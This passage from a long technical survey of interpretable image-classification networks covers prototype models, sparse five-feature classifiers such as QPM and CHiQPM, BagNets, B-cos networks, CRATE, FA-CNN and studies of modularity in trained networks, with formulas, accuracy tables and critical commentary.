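| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 0.93 |

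Of the ten prototypes in a typical ConvNeXt decision, only four count towards the predicted species. The high purity is largely due to ConvNeXt, a newer backbone, since PIP-Net reaches only 0.65 with ResNet-50. The body-part labels record only where a prototype matches, so purity also can't rule out Hoffmann and colleagues' main worry, that a prototype can match wings every time and still respond partly to compression.

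Most prototype networks handle only closely related classes, such as kinds of bird or car, although *ProtoQuant* (2026) is also meant for general pictures. Nauta and colleagues tried PIP-Net on 158 varied ImageNet classes, without tuning it for accuracy on them. It scored 85% with 262 prototypes, while an ordinary ConvNeXt scored 91%, so PIP-Net made about two thirds more errors. PIP-Net also detects whether a part is present but doesn't count how often it appears, so it can't tell apart classes that differ only in the number of some part.

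PIP-Net's prototypes are shared among fewer species than its design allows. The final step of the ConvNeXt version has room for 768 × 200 = 153,600 weights, but 99.3% are zero. This leaves about 1,075 weights for 495 prototypes, so the average prototype counts towards roughly two species. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) object in *QPM* that some of these prototypes have become detectors for a single class. An explanation based on such a prototype would amount to calling a bird a cardinal because it contains something cardinal-like. Their measurements suggest that such extreme cases are not typical. On CUB-200, an average PIP-Net prototype concentrated about 24% of its total response on one species. That is still far more than the 3% for the features of their own model, which they designed to be shared between classes.

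### From two million weights to five thousand

The size of the final step depends on how many features count towards each class. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and ordinary training connects all of them to all 1,000 ImageNet classes:

2,048 × 1,000 = 2,048,000 weights

With five features per class there are only

5 × 1,000 = 5,000 weights

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, showed how to remove most of the weights from the final step of a finished network. They keep the backbone frozen and fit a new final step by minimising

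prediction error + λ · (α · Σ|w| + (1 − α) · ½ · Σw²)

This penalty is called the elastic net. The sum of absolute values sets weights to exactly zero, because it falls as much when a weight shrinks from 0.01 to 0 as when one shrinks from 1.01 to 1. The sum of squares barely falls when an already small weight shrinks, so it would leave many tiny weights, but it makes the result more stable when several features are similar. The setting α divides the penalty between the two. Wong and colleagues fit the final step for a series of values of λ, from one that removes every weight to one that keeps nearly all of them, so a user can choose the balance between accuracy and the number of weights kept.

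Cutting the final step to between 20 and 30 features per class lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74.03% to 72.24%. Oikarinen and colleagues lost about as much accuracy with a similar cut.

Wong and colleagues tested what people would miss if they saw only the ten largest weights for each class, with the network left unchanged.

| Features used for each class | Ordinary final step | Sparse final step |
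|---|---|---|
| All | 74.03% | 72.24% |
| Only the ten with the largest weights | 58.46% | 69.78% |
| All except those ten | 55.22% | 10.84% |

The ordinary network's top ten features are not enough to reproduce its decisions, and it still classifies most pictures correctly without them. A list of its top features would therefore mislead readers about how it works. For the sparse version, such a list includes nearly all the features that matter to its decisions.

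The features still have no names. To find out what each one responds to, Wong and colleagues used post-hoc methods, such as generating artificial pictures that activate it as strongly as possible. For ordinary networks, such pictures are often hard to interpret. Their examples instead come from a network trained to resist calculated noise, whose accuracy was only 61.23% before they cut its final step. For the class "quill", its features seemed to respond to a feathery texture and to a glass bottle in the background. A reader could conclude that the network might miss a quill without an inkwell.

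### Retraining the backbone to fit

Twenty features per class is still a lot to keep in mind, but going down to five on a frozen backbone greatly reduces accuracy. In a comparison by Norrenbrock and colleagues, Wong and colleagues' method scored 58.0% on ImageNet with five features per class, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

Norrenbrock's group at Leibniz University Hannover recovered most of this loss by training the backbone again after making the final step sparse. *Take 5* (2023) describes their first version, the SLDD-Model. The method starts from a trained network, selects a small number of features, fits a sparse final step to them, and then trains the rest of the network with that step fixed. With 50 features in total and five per class, it scored 72.7% on ImageNet. Classes have to share features because there are far fewer features than classes.

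The weights in the SLDD-Model can still take any value, which makes two classes hard to compare. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) allows only three relations between a feature and a class: positive, negative or neutral. QPM, the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, allows only two, since a feature either belongs to a class or doesn't. Every class has exactly five features, and its score is their sum.

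### How QPM chooses its features

QPM starts with an ordinary network whose training encourages different features to respond to different places in the picture. It then has to choose 50 of the 2,048 features and assign five of them to each class. Norrenbrock and colleagues treat both choices as one optimisation problem. Let s(d) be 1 if the model keeps feature d and 0 if not, and let w(c,d) be 1 if feature d belongs to class c. They maximise

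Σ a(c,d)·w(c,d)·s(d) − Σ r(d,d′)·s(d)·s(d′) + Σ b(d)·s(d)

The number a(c,d) is the correlation between class c and feature d in the training pictures, so the first sum favours features that predict the classes they are assigned to. The number r(d,d′) is high if features d and d′ are nearly interchangeable, and the second sum penalises keeping both. The last sum favours features that respond to a small area. The problem is quadratic because it multiplies unknowns in pairs. Any solution must also keep exactly 50 features, give each class exactly five, and never give two classes the same five.

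An invented example shows why all of this is needed. Suppose a collection of dog breeds includes the Rottweiler and the Doberman, and the model may keep three of the following four features and give each breed two. The table shows the correlations.

| Feature | Rottweiler | Doberman |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-tan coat | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dark coat with tan marks | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Broad head | 0.40 | −0.20 |
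| Narrow head | −0.20 | 0.40 |

Giving both coat features to both breeds would score 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90, but the rules forbid this because nothing would distinguish the breeds. The next best choice gives both coat features to the Doberman, and the first coat feature and the broad head to the Rottweiler, for 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85. This choice uses two features to describe the same coat. Keeping one coat feature and both heads scores 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. If the penalty for keeping two nearly identical features is 0.5, the choice with two coat features drops to 1.35, and the one with both heads scores highest.

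A real QPM trained on ImageNet learned much the same description. It assigned both breeds the same four features and distinguished them only by a feature on the head. It misclassified a Doberman as a Rottweiler in a picture that didn't show the head, an error that a reader of the description could have predicted.

The method accepts a solution within about 1% of the best possible score. Finding one took under four hours for birds and about 11 hours for ImageNet on an ordinary processor. Norrenbrock and colleagues then fix the assignment and retrain the backbone, as in the SLDD-Model.

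The table compares these models with others built on ResNet-50. It includes CHiQPM (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), the successor to QPM. The bird pictures are again cropped.

| Model | Features in total | Features per class | CUB-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 76.1% |
| Sparse final step, frozen backbone | 809 (birds), 1,627 (ImageNet) | 5 | 78.0% | 58.0% |
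| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 | 84.5% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 50 | 5 | 85.3% | 75.3% |

CHiQPM is 1.3 points less accurate than the ordinary network on birds and 0.8 points less accurate on ImageNet, where it makes about 3% more errors. The label-free concept model lost 4.2 points with the same backbone, despite using several times as many concepts per class. The comparison may slightly favour the compact models, because on ImageNet they started from an already trained network and trained for another 40 passes through the data. QPM's optimisation adds little accuracy over Q-SENN at this size, but its advantage grows with fewer features, reaching 1.5 points on birds with 20 features.

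### Whether the shared features mean anything

With 5,000 links and 50 features, the average feature in an ImageNet model belongs to 100 classes. I find it hard to think of 50 visual properties that describe dogs, vehicles, tools and food equally well, so I suspect many of these features are polysemantic. Norrenbrock and colleagues accept that polysemantic features probably still occur in QPM and are hard to measure. A shared visual property is easier to imagine for birds, where the average feature belongs to 20 fairly similar species.

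High accuracy doesn't show that a model's features are meaningful to people. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five features out of 50, so even a random assignment could give every ImageNet class its own set, and a retrained backbone might learn to fit it. Better evidence is that similar species tend to share features. Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of species that are most alike according to human labels, and measured how similar each model's descriptions of the pairs were, relative to those labels. The ordinary network scored 34.0%, QPM 47.9% and CHiQPM 75.0%. QPM distinguishes the Shiny Cowbird from the Bronzed Cowbird by a feature located on the eye, and people also tell them apart by the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye.

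Pairs of classes that differ in a single feature are the easiest to explain, but they are rare in QPM. CHiQPM creates more of them by requiring many classes that the original network treats as similar to share four of their five features. But only the differing feature can help training tell such a pair apart, and Norrenbrock and colleagues calculate that, at typical values, training pushes on it about 4,000 times harder than on the shared ones. This adds to the pressure on the eye feature to respond to anything that marks a Bronzed Cowbird, much as a concept score can leak information about the class.

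They counter this with an extra training term that rewards all five features of the correct class equally and discourages the other 45. The term did not change accuracy on birds, but it raised the features' agreement with human labels from 3.0 to 3.8 on their scale and cut the share of features active on a typical picture from 39.9% to 22.3%. So the pressure is weaker, but these averages don't show whether the eye feature has stopped responding to the rest of the bird.

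CHiQPM can also return a group of classes when its prediction is uncertain. It ranks the features of the predicted class by how strongly they respond, and can include other classes that share the strongest features in the same order. For a Bronzed Cowbird whose eye was pale and hard to see, it detected clear evidence of a black bird but not of a red eye, and returned several black species, including the right one. Norrenbrock and colleagues use labeled pictures to set how large the groups must be to contain the correct class a chosen share of the time.

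These readable groups are larger than necessary, which the accuracy table doesn't show. To include the right species 90% of the time, CHiQPM needed 1.73 species on average, while a standard method applied to the same model's scores needed 1.32. At 95%, the averages were 9.05 and 2.41. Norrenbrock and colleagues call the method competitive, which is fair at 90% but not at 95%, where its groups are nearly four times as large.

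### What stays in the backbone

A person can check all 5,000 links between features and classes in a five-feature ImageNet classifier in an afternoon. Those links are the whole computation in the final step, so they give a completely faithful account of it. But only about two million of the original ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights are in that step. The rest compute the features, and they remain as opaque as before in these models.

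Heat maps show where in the picture a feature responds, but not what it responds to there. A feature that responds at a cowbird's eye might depend on the eye's colour, its contrast with the feathers or, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, how the image file was saved.

Retraining also moves some of the sorting from the two million weights of the original final step into the backbone, where nobody can read it. With a frozen backbone, five features per class gave 58.0% accuracy on ImageNet. CHiQPM reached 75.3% only because its backbone learned features that suit the short final step. In the extreme case, a backbone could compute one feature for each class, and the final step would have only 1,000 links and explain nothing. Limiting the model to 50 features rules out that extreme, but a shorter final step doesn't always mean that people understand more of the model.

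Zimmermann and colleagues use DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabeled pictures, as the backbone and keep its weights frozen. A small additional network turns its output into new features, from which QPM picks 50 and assigns five to each class. They report higher accuracy than linear probing on the same backbone, but linear probing has no additional network, so the gain may come from the extra trainable layers and not from the readable final step. In one example, the Brewer's Blackbird and the Rusty Blackbird share four features. The Brewer's Blackbird's fifth is located on the beak, which birdwatchers also use to identify it. What that feature measures about the beak depends on the added network and DINOv2, and neither is readable.

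## BagNets, B-cos networks and CRATE: changing what every layer computes

Five-feature classifiers have a readable final step, but their backbone is still opaque. Some researchers have tried to change the backbone itself, by limiting how much of the image each feature can draw on, by changing how each unit responds, or by deriving each layer from a stated objective.

### BagNets: votes from small patches

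Before deep learning, the best image classifiers counted small visual features and ignored where in the picture they were. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built neural networks on the same principle and called them BagNets. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, with 1 by 1 convolutions, which don't. Each feature in the last layer then depends on only a small square of the picture, which is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The network computes 2,048 features for each of these patches, and every patch votes on every class. The score for class c is the average vote:

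s(c) = (1/N) · Σₚ w(c) · f(xₚ)

Here N is the number of patches, f(xₚ) is the list of features for patch p, and w(c) is the list of weights for class c, shared by all patches. Each vote depends only on its own patch, so a map of the votes shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the score.

Brendel and Bethge measured top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose label is among the five highest-scoring classes. This is more lenient than top-1 accuracy. The BagNet with 17-pixel patches, each covering about 0.6% of a picture, scored 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. The one with 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2%, scored 87.6%. The older feature-counting classifiers reached at most about 75%. VGG-16, an ordinary network, scored 90.1% in the same experiments, apparently on the same measure.

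A classifier can therefore label most ImageNet pictures without using information about how their parts fit together. A BagNet gives a picture of five loose wheels a higher score for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. This reflects ImageNet more than vision in general, since Brendel and Bethge conclude that ImageNet doesn't require a classifier to use shape.

Ordinary networks seem to use some of the same shortcuts. Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures, keeping their local textures but destroying their overall shapes. People found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise, but VGG-16 still scored 79.4%. The scrambling method doesn't work for ResNets, so Brendel and Bethge also tried covering patches of a picture one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects of covering distant patches add up exactly to the joint effect. In VGG-16, the effects nearly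 added up for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but the match was less close in deeper and more accurate networks. Those networks seem to combine distant parts of a picture, which may account for some of their lead over BagNets.

The votes make some mistakes easy to understand. A BagNet recognises the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers are often photographed holding one. It labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like those of a green apple.

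The maps can also help identify which parts of an image other networks rely on. When Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 small squares that a 17-pixel BagNet rated highest, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.263. Covering the squares chosen by the best of four post-hoc methods reduced it only to 0.379, even though those methods had full access to ResNet-50.

A person can see where the evidence for a BagNet's final decision came from and how the network added it up. Brendel and Bethge define interpretability in this narrow sense. The network that turns a patch of fingers into a vote for "tench" is still deep and opaque. A BagNet is also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 pictures per second compared with 570.

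### B-cos networks: units that respond to a match

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, let features see the whole picture and changed the units instead. An ordinary unit's weighted sum can be written as

w · x = ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(x, w)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the list of inputs x, treated as an arrow, and ‖w‖ is the length of the weights. The cosine is 1 if the two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A B-cos unit fixes the length of its weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

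B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ · sign(cos(x, w))

The B-cos transform multiplies the weighted sum ŵ · x by |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹, where ŵ is the weight vector w scaled to length 1. If B is 1, the cosine factor disappears. B is usually set to 2.

For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the input, outputs 5. For a unit with weights (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6, so the weighted sum is 3 and the B-cos output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. An ordinary unit can make up for a poor match with larger weights, but a B-cos unit reaches its maximum only if its weights point in the same direction as the input. Training rewards high scores for the correct class, so it pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that identify that class.

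For any given picture, the extra factor is just a number. Each unit therefore computes a plain weighted sum whose weights are ŵ times that number, and each layer is a table of such weights. Tables applied one after another multiply into a single table:

scores = W_L · … · W₂ · W₁ · x = W(x) · x

Suppose the first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the input is again (3, 4). With B = 2, they output 1.8 and 3.2. A unit in the next layer with weights (0.6, 0.8) turns these into 3.61. Multiplying the tables gives the same result directly from the input:

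0.357 × 3 + 0.635 × 4 = 1.07 + 2.54 = 3.61

The first input contributed 1.07 and the second 2.54, which add up to the whole output. In a full network of any depth, the same calculation gives each pixel's exact contribution to a class score.

Ordinary networks that replace negative values with zero also reduce to a weighted sum for each picture, but their weights are usually hard for people to interpret. They also add constants that the weights don't include. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that these constants can account for most of the difference between the scores of a network's top two classes, so they removed the constants from their convolutional networks. They also gave each pixel six values instead of three, adding the complement of each colour. This lets dark pixels contribute to a score and lets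 the weights be displayed in colour. The displayed weights often look like the object, with the background faded out.

To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine pictures of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the picture of that class. The explanations from a B-cos ResNet-50 averaged 90.2%. Integrated Gradients, a common post-hoc method, scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50.

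Results on medical images are less encouraging. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) includes one set of results in which the built-in explanations scored 13.2% on a measure of localisation, or 16.2% after a change to remove artefacts. Grad-CAM, a standard post-hoc heat map, scored 14.1% on an ordinary network.

### What the B-cos map leaves out

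The map W(x) is exact for one picture, but it doesn't explain why the network arrived at those weights, so a reader can see what counted in a decision without being able to tell what would have changed it. In the small example above, if the first input rose from 3 to 6, the old weights would give 0.357 × 6 + 0.635 × 4 = 4.68. The network's output would actually be 4.17, because the new input changes the cosines and therefore the weights.

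An exact map can also be unhelpful. Some of Böhle and colleagues' networks drew strong positive evidence for every class from the edges of the picture, then used the object to subtract evidence from the wrong classes. The maps therefore correctly highlighted the picture's edges. Böhle and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the training targets so that wrong classes should score near zero instead of far below it.

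In one layer of a B-cos network, Böhle and colleagues found units for wheels, faces, snouts, eyes and watermarks. They checked each unit's 100 strongest responses by hand, and all of them matched the unit's label. But these are five selected units, and the B-cos design does not require each unit to represent only one concept.

### What B-cos networks cost

The table compares B-cos networks with ordinary networks of the same design. It includes vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a picture into patches and pass information between them.

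| Network | Ordinary | B-cos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 76.6% | −1.7 |
| ResNet-152, longer training | 82.3% | 80.2% | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 82.5% | 77.5% | −5.0 |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | −10.3 |
| ViT-Small | 74.4% | 69.2% | −5.2 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | −0.9 |
| ViT-Large | 75.8% | 75.1% | −0.7 |
| ViT-Base with four convolutional layers first | 76.8% | 77.1% | +0.3 |

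The loss of accuracy is large for small transformers but almost disappears for large ones, so the restriction may matter little in a big enough network. The transformers also keep one kind of constant, which encodes each patch's position, so their maps are not quite complete. ConvNeXt loses five points, perhaps because its designers had carefully tuned the training procedure for the ordinary version.

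When Böhle and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks without constants, most of the gaps vanished or reversed, and the B-cos ResNet-50 was 2.4 points ahead. The table gives the fairer comparison, though, because a complete explanation requires removing the constants. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 improved the explanations but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. The original B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run.

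Researchers no longer have to train a B-cos network from scratch. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) observed that an ordinary network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and added constants. They raised B to 2, removed the constants and continued training. For one convolutional network, this was 4.7 times faster than training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy, and for a small transformer it was 9 times faster. They also converted CLIP, the opaque model behind many concept bottlenecks. Others have since used B-cos units to generate images, in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), and to process graphs, in *B-cos GNNs* (2026).

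### CRATE: layers derived from an objective

A B-cos map explains one decision at a time. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, wanted to explain why a network has the layers it has. A transformer turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers called a token. Each of its layers has an attention block, which lets tokens exchange information, and a second block that processes each token separately. Engineers arrived at this arrangement mostly by trial and error. Yu and colleagues derived a similar one, called CRATE, from an objective they call sparse rate reduction:

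maximise R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ · ‖Z‖₀

Z is a table with one column for each token. The first term estimates how much storage the tokens would need if someone recorded them to within a small error ε:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(Nε²)) · Z Zᵀ)

where N is the number of tokens and d is how many numbers each one contains. It is large if the tokens spread out in many directions. The second term, Rᶜ, adds up the same kind of estimate for K groups, U₁ to U_K, each of which allows only a few directions. The last term counts the numbers in Z that aren't zero, and λ sets its importance. A network does well on this objective if its tokens fit into a few simple groups, the groups differ from one another, and each token has few nonzero numbers.

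Each layer of CRATE takes two small steps towards this goal. One step reduces Rᶜ by moving each token towards the tokens it resembles within each group. After some approximations, the formula for this step is almost the same as the formula for attention. An ordinary attention block uses separate tables of weights to compute the queries and keys it compares and the values it combines, while CRATE uses the single table U_k for all three.

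The other step makes the tokens sparse. If Z′ is the result of the first step, the layer computes

Z_next = ReLU(Z′ + η · Dᵀ(Z′ − D·Z′) − η·λ)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, η is the size of the step and D is a "dictionary" of patterns for describing tokens. The subtraction at the end removes small values. If η·λ is 0.1 and the middle term is zero, 0.8 becomes 0.7 and 0.06 becomes 0.

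Every block in CRATE therefore has a stated purpose. The derivation is less exact than its formulas look, because Yu and colleagues replaced several terms that were too hard to compute with simpler ones. More importantly, the derivation doesn't determine the numbers in U and D. Ordinary training sets them by reducing classification errors, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) accordingly separates forward "optimization" from backward "learning".

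Training could produce layers that no longer serve the objective, so Yu and colleagues measured its two terms, compression and sparsity, on 1,000 pictures. Both improved from layer to layer in most cases, whereas an untrained CRATE did not optimise them effectively. This is good evidence that the trained layers do what they were designed to do. Most architectures can't be tested this way because nobody has specified what their layers are for.

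The derivation of CRATE explains why a layer has a dictionary, but not whether an entry in it stands for fur, the edge of a wheel or several unrelated things. The longer *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023) uses post-hoc methods to study what the representations mean, and reports clearer meanings than in ordinary transformers. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also notes that CRATE's features tend to outline the objects in a picture, even though nobody trained it to do so.

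### CRATE's accuracy

Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with ordinary vision transformers, using only ImageNet-1k for training.

| Model | Weights | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 million | 69.2% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% |

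CRATE trails an ordinary transformer of similar size by 4.8 points at about 6 million weights and by 1.6 points at about 22 million. Yu and colleagues call this similar performance, which is generous for the smaller model. The ordinary transformers in this comparison were not especially strong, since Böhle and colleagues' ordinary ViT-Small did better, at 74.4%. Enlarging CRATE from 22.8 to 77.6 million weights added only half a point.

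Yang and colleagues suspected that the sparsifying block was too small, because the corresponding block in an ordinary transformer has eight times as many weights. They made three changes and called the result CRATE-α. In a version with large patches, a bigger dictionary raised accuracy by 5.3 points. Using a separate dictionary to turn the sparse description back into a token added another 2.0 points. The last change, a shortcut that carries the input around the block, brought the total gain to about 8 points.

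CRATE-α, trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection with 8-pixel patches, reached 83.2% at Base size and 85.1% at Large size. The best earlier CRATE at Base size had scored 79.5%. Yang and colleagues give 84.0% for an ordinary ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, so CRATE-α-Base is close to an ordinary transformer but has four times as many patches to process.

The changes make CRATE more like the ordinary transformer it was meant to replace, although Yang and colleagues say they preserve its mathematical interpretability. The new block first computes ReLU(η·Dᵀ·Z′ − η·λ), which is an ordinary layer whose units all share the same constant. It then repeats the step once with a correction, multiplies the result by the second dictionary and adds the input back. An ordinary transformer block does the same without the repetition. Because the second dictionary is separate from the first, the block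 no longer has to describe tokens using the patterns it found in them. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore came from loosening the constraints that the derivation had imposed.

### Keeping features lined up with classes

CRATE's features have a purpose, but they are not named. In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) propose FA-CNN, a convolutional network in which every feature belongs to a class. In an ordinary convolutional network, a pattern in one layer's fifth feature map may end up in any map of the next layer. FA-CNN keeps the maps in the same order from the first layer to the last. With 600 maps and 100 classes, each class has six maps, and its score is their average.

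To keep the order, each layer is allowed to change the maps only slightly. If X_L is the set of maps after layer L, then

X_L = ReLU((1 − 1/L) · X_{L−1} + (1/L) · tanh(F(X_{L−1})))

where F stands for the layer's usual convolutions and tanh limits their output to between −1 and 1. At layer 10, nine tenths of each value comes from the layer before. Apart from the ReLU and occasional reductions in resolution, each map is a running average of what all the layers so far have proposed. Farvardin and Chapman prove that, after rescaling, no value changes by more than 1/24 per layer in a network of 24 layers. They also prove that averaging a class's maps in the last layer gives exactly its Grad-CAM heat map, so nobody has to compute one afterwards.

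A reader can therefore see how the evidence for a class changes from layer to layer. In a picture of a stork, the stork maps at first respond partly to the grass. That response fades after layer 9, and from layer 12 onwards the maps respond mainly to the bird.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA-CNN | 93.1% | 77.0% | 81.8% |
| Same network without the alignment | 93.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
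| ResNet-18, same simple training | 93.6% | 74.0% | 77.7% |
| Best ResNet, standard training | 94.9% | 78.1% | 83.4% |

CIFAR-100 has small pictures in 100 classes, and ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. Aligning the features did not reduce accuracy on any of the datasets. FA-CNN is one to two points less accurate than the best ResNet, but Farvardin and Chapman trained it with a simpler method and don't report its accuracy with the standard one.

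A map's name identifies the class it supports but not the feature it detects. A stork map might respond to legs, feathers or water, and the convolutions inside F can still mix information from all 600 maps. The maps also show only evidence for a class, so in a picture of a shipping crate next to a rubbish bin, they can't show that the bin counted against "crate".

Like ProtoPNet, FA-CNN doesn't share its parts between classes. At six maps per class, every layer would need 6,000 maps for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and an ordinary 3 by 3 convolution between two layers would have 324 million weights. Farvardin and Chapman have not tested the design at that size.

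### Thousands of units remain

None of these networks is small enough for a person to examine in full. A BagNet has 2,048 features in its last layer alone, CRATE-Base has 22.8 million weights, and the FA-CNN for 100 classes has 14,400 feature maps across its 24 layers. Their designers changed what the units compute but left them densely connected, whereas weight-sparse training removes most of the connections.

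A B-cos explanation is also large. It has six weights for each pixel, or 301,056 for one class and one picture. People can take it in only because the weights form an image they recognise at a glance. Every new picture produces a new set of weights, and spending a minute on each of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set would take about 35 days without a break.

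## Networks trained to divide into modules

Designers of neural module networks have to decide what the modules are. If training could produce the modules instead, designers would not have to list the parts of a thousand categories in advance.

People use the word "module" for at least three properties of a group of units. The group may form a cluster in the wiring, with strong connections inside it and weak ones to everything else. It may specialise, so that it matters more for some classes than for others. Or it may have a function that a person can state, such as finding petals. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* measures wiring separately from specialisation. These distinctions matter because a tightly connected group can contribute equally to every class, and a group that matters only for trucks can work in a way that nobody can describe.

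### Clusters in ordinary networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for clusters in the wiring of trained networks. They treated a network as a graph, in which the units are points and the connections are lines. A line's thickness is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. Their measure is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the cluster) / (total weight at the cluster's units)

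The n-cut is a sum over all the clusters. If the connections at one cluster's units have a total weight of 20, and 4 of that leads outside, the cluster adds 4/20, or 0.2. With four clusters of equal size, the n-cut is 0 if there are no connections between them. It is about 3 if the connections don't depend on the clusters, because three quarters of the weight then leaves each one. Checking every division would take far too long, so an algorithm called spectral clustering looks for one with a low n-cut.

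A few large weights can form clusters by chance, so the fair comparison is with shuffled copies of the same network, which have the same weights in each layer but in random places. An earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), made 320 shuffled copies of each network and divided the networks and copies into four clusters each. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST was more clustered, with a lower n-cut, than all its copies, as were about two thirds of those trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, only one network in ten was more clustered than all its copies, and half were less clustered than all their copies.

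Filan and colleagues conclude that trained networks are typically more clustered than untrained ones, and often more than shuffled ones. Neither comparison shows that the clusters are separate enough to study one at a time. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues divided a layer of a small CIFAR-10 network into two clusters. Only 60% of the sum of the squared weights lay inside the clusters, compared with the 50% a random division would give.

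The clusters also depend on the method used to find them. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange and colleagues grouped units using either upstream information, from the input side, or downstream information, from the output side. Upstream methods mostly agreed with one another, as did downstream methods, but the two families produced quite different clusters. They also found that dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made networks much more modular.

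### One function, learned twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules by function instead of wiring. To find which of a trained network's weights a chosen subtask needs, they froze the network and trained a mask that either keeps each weight or sets it to zero. Every weight starts with a 90% probability of being kept. Training on the subtask adjusts these probabilities, and a penalty lowers them for weights the subtask doesn't need.

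They used the masks to check whether a network specialises, meaning that it uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses modules, meaning that it applies the same weights wherever it needs the same function. In one experiment, the network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to return the last two digits of a + b and of c + d, so a single adder could compute both.

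The networks learned two adders, even the LSTM, which processes its input over several steps and so had time to use one adder twice. When the researchers kept only the weights needed for a + b, the LSTM got every a + b sum right but only 1% of the others, no better than guessing among 100 answers. When they removed those weights instead, it got 2% of the a + b sums right and 100% of the others.

The removal test is the more convincing half of this experiment. Golechha and colleagues mention that other researchers have found subnetworks that perform a task well inside networks with random weights, so a mask can create a function as well as reveal one. But if a network still adds c and d perfectly after losing everything it needs to add a and b, it must have learned addition twice.

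Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is moving the data. To use one adder for both pairs, a network has to bring each pair to the same place in the same format, but its ordinary layers change the numbers while passing them on. In a related test, one network learned to add and to multiply using the same input and output units. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle, and multiplication used about 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Sharing seemed to depend more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on how similar the operations were.

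Spare capacity probably also affects how much a network reuses its weights. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of tasks that used the same handwritten digits, with the pixels rearranged differently for each task. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each rearrangement and reused the other layers, but it shared few weights between tasks until it had almost no unused weights left.

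The same thing happened with language. SCAN is a collection of commands, such as "jump twice", that networks translate into sequences of moves. The researchers took networks that had learned all the commands and trained masks on a portion that still illustrated every rule. The masks removed weights that the networks needed for the remaining commands, so the networks had not stored the rules in one place and reused them for every command. Similarly, the "cube" module of Mascharka and colleagues had learned to find cubes in familiar colours.

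Image classifiers also had weights that only one class needed. The researchers removed these weights by training masks on CIFAR-10 with that class left out. Accuracy fell sharply for the left-out class and barely changed for the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the networks labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

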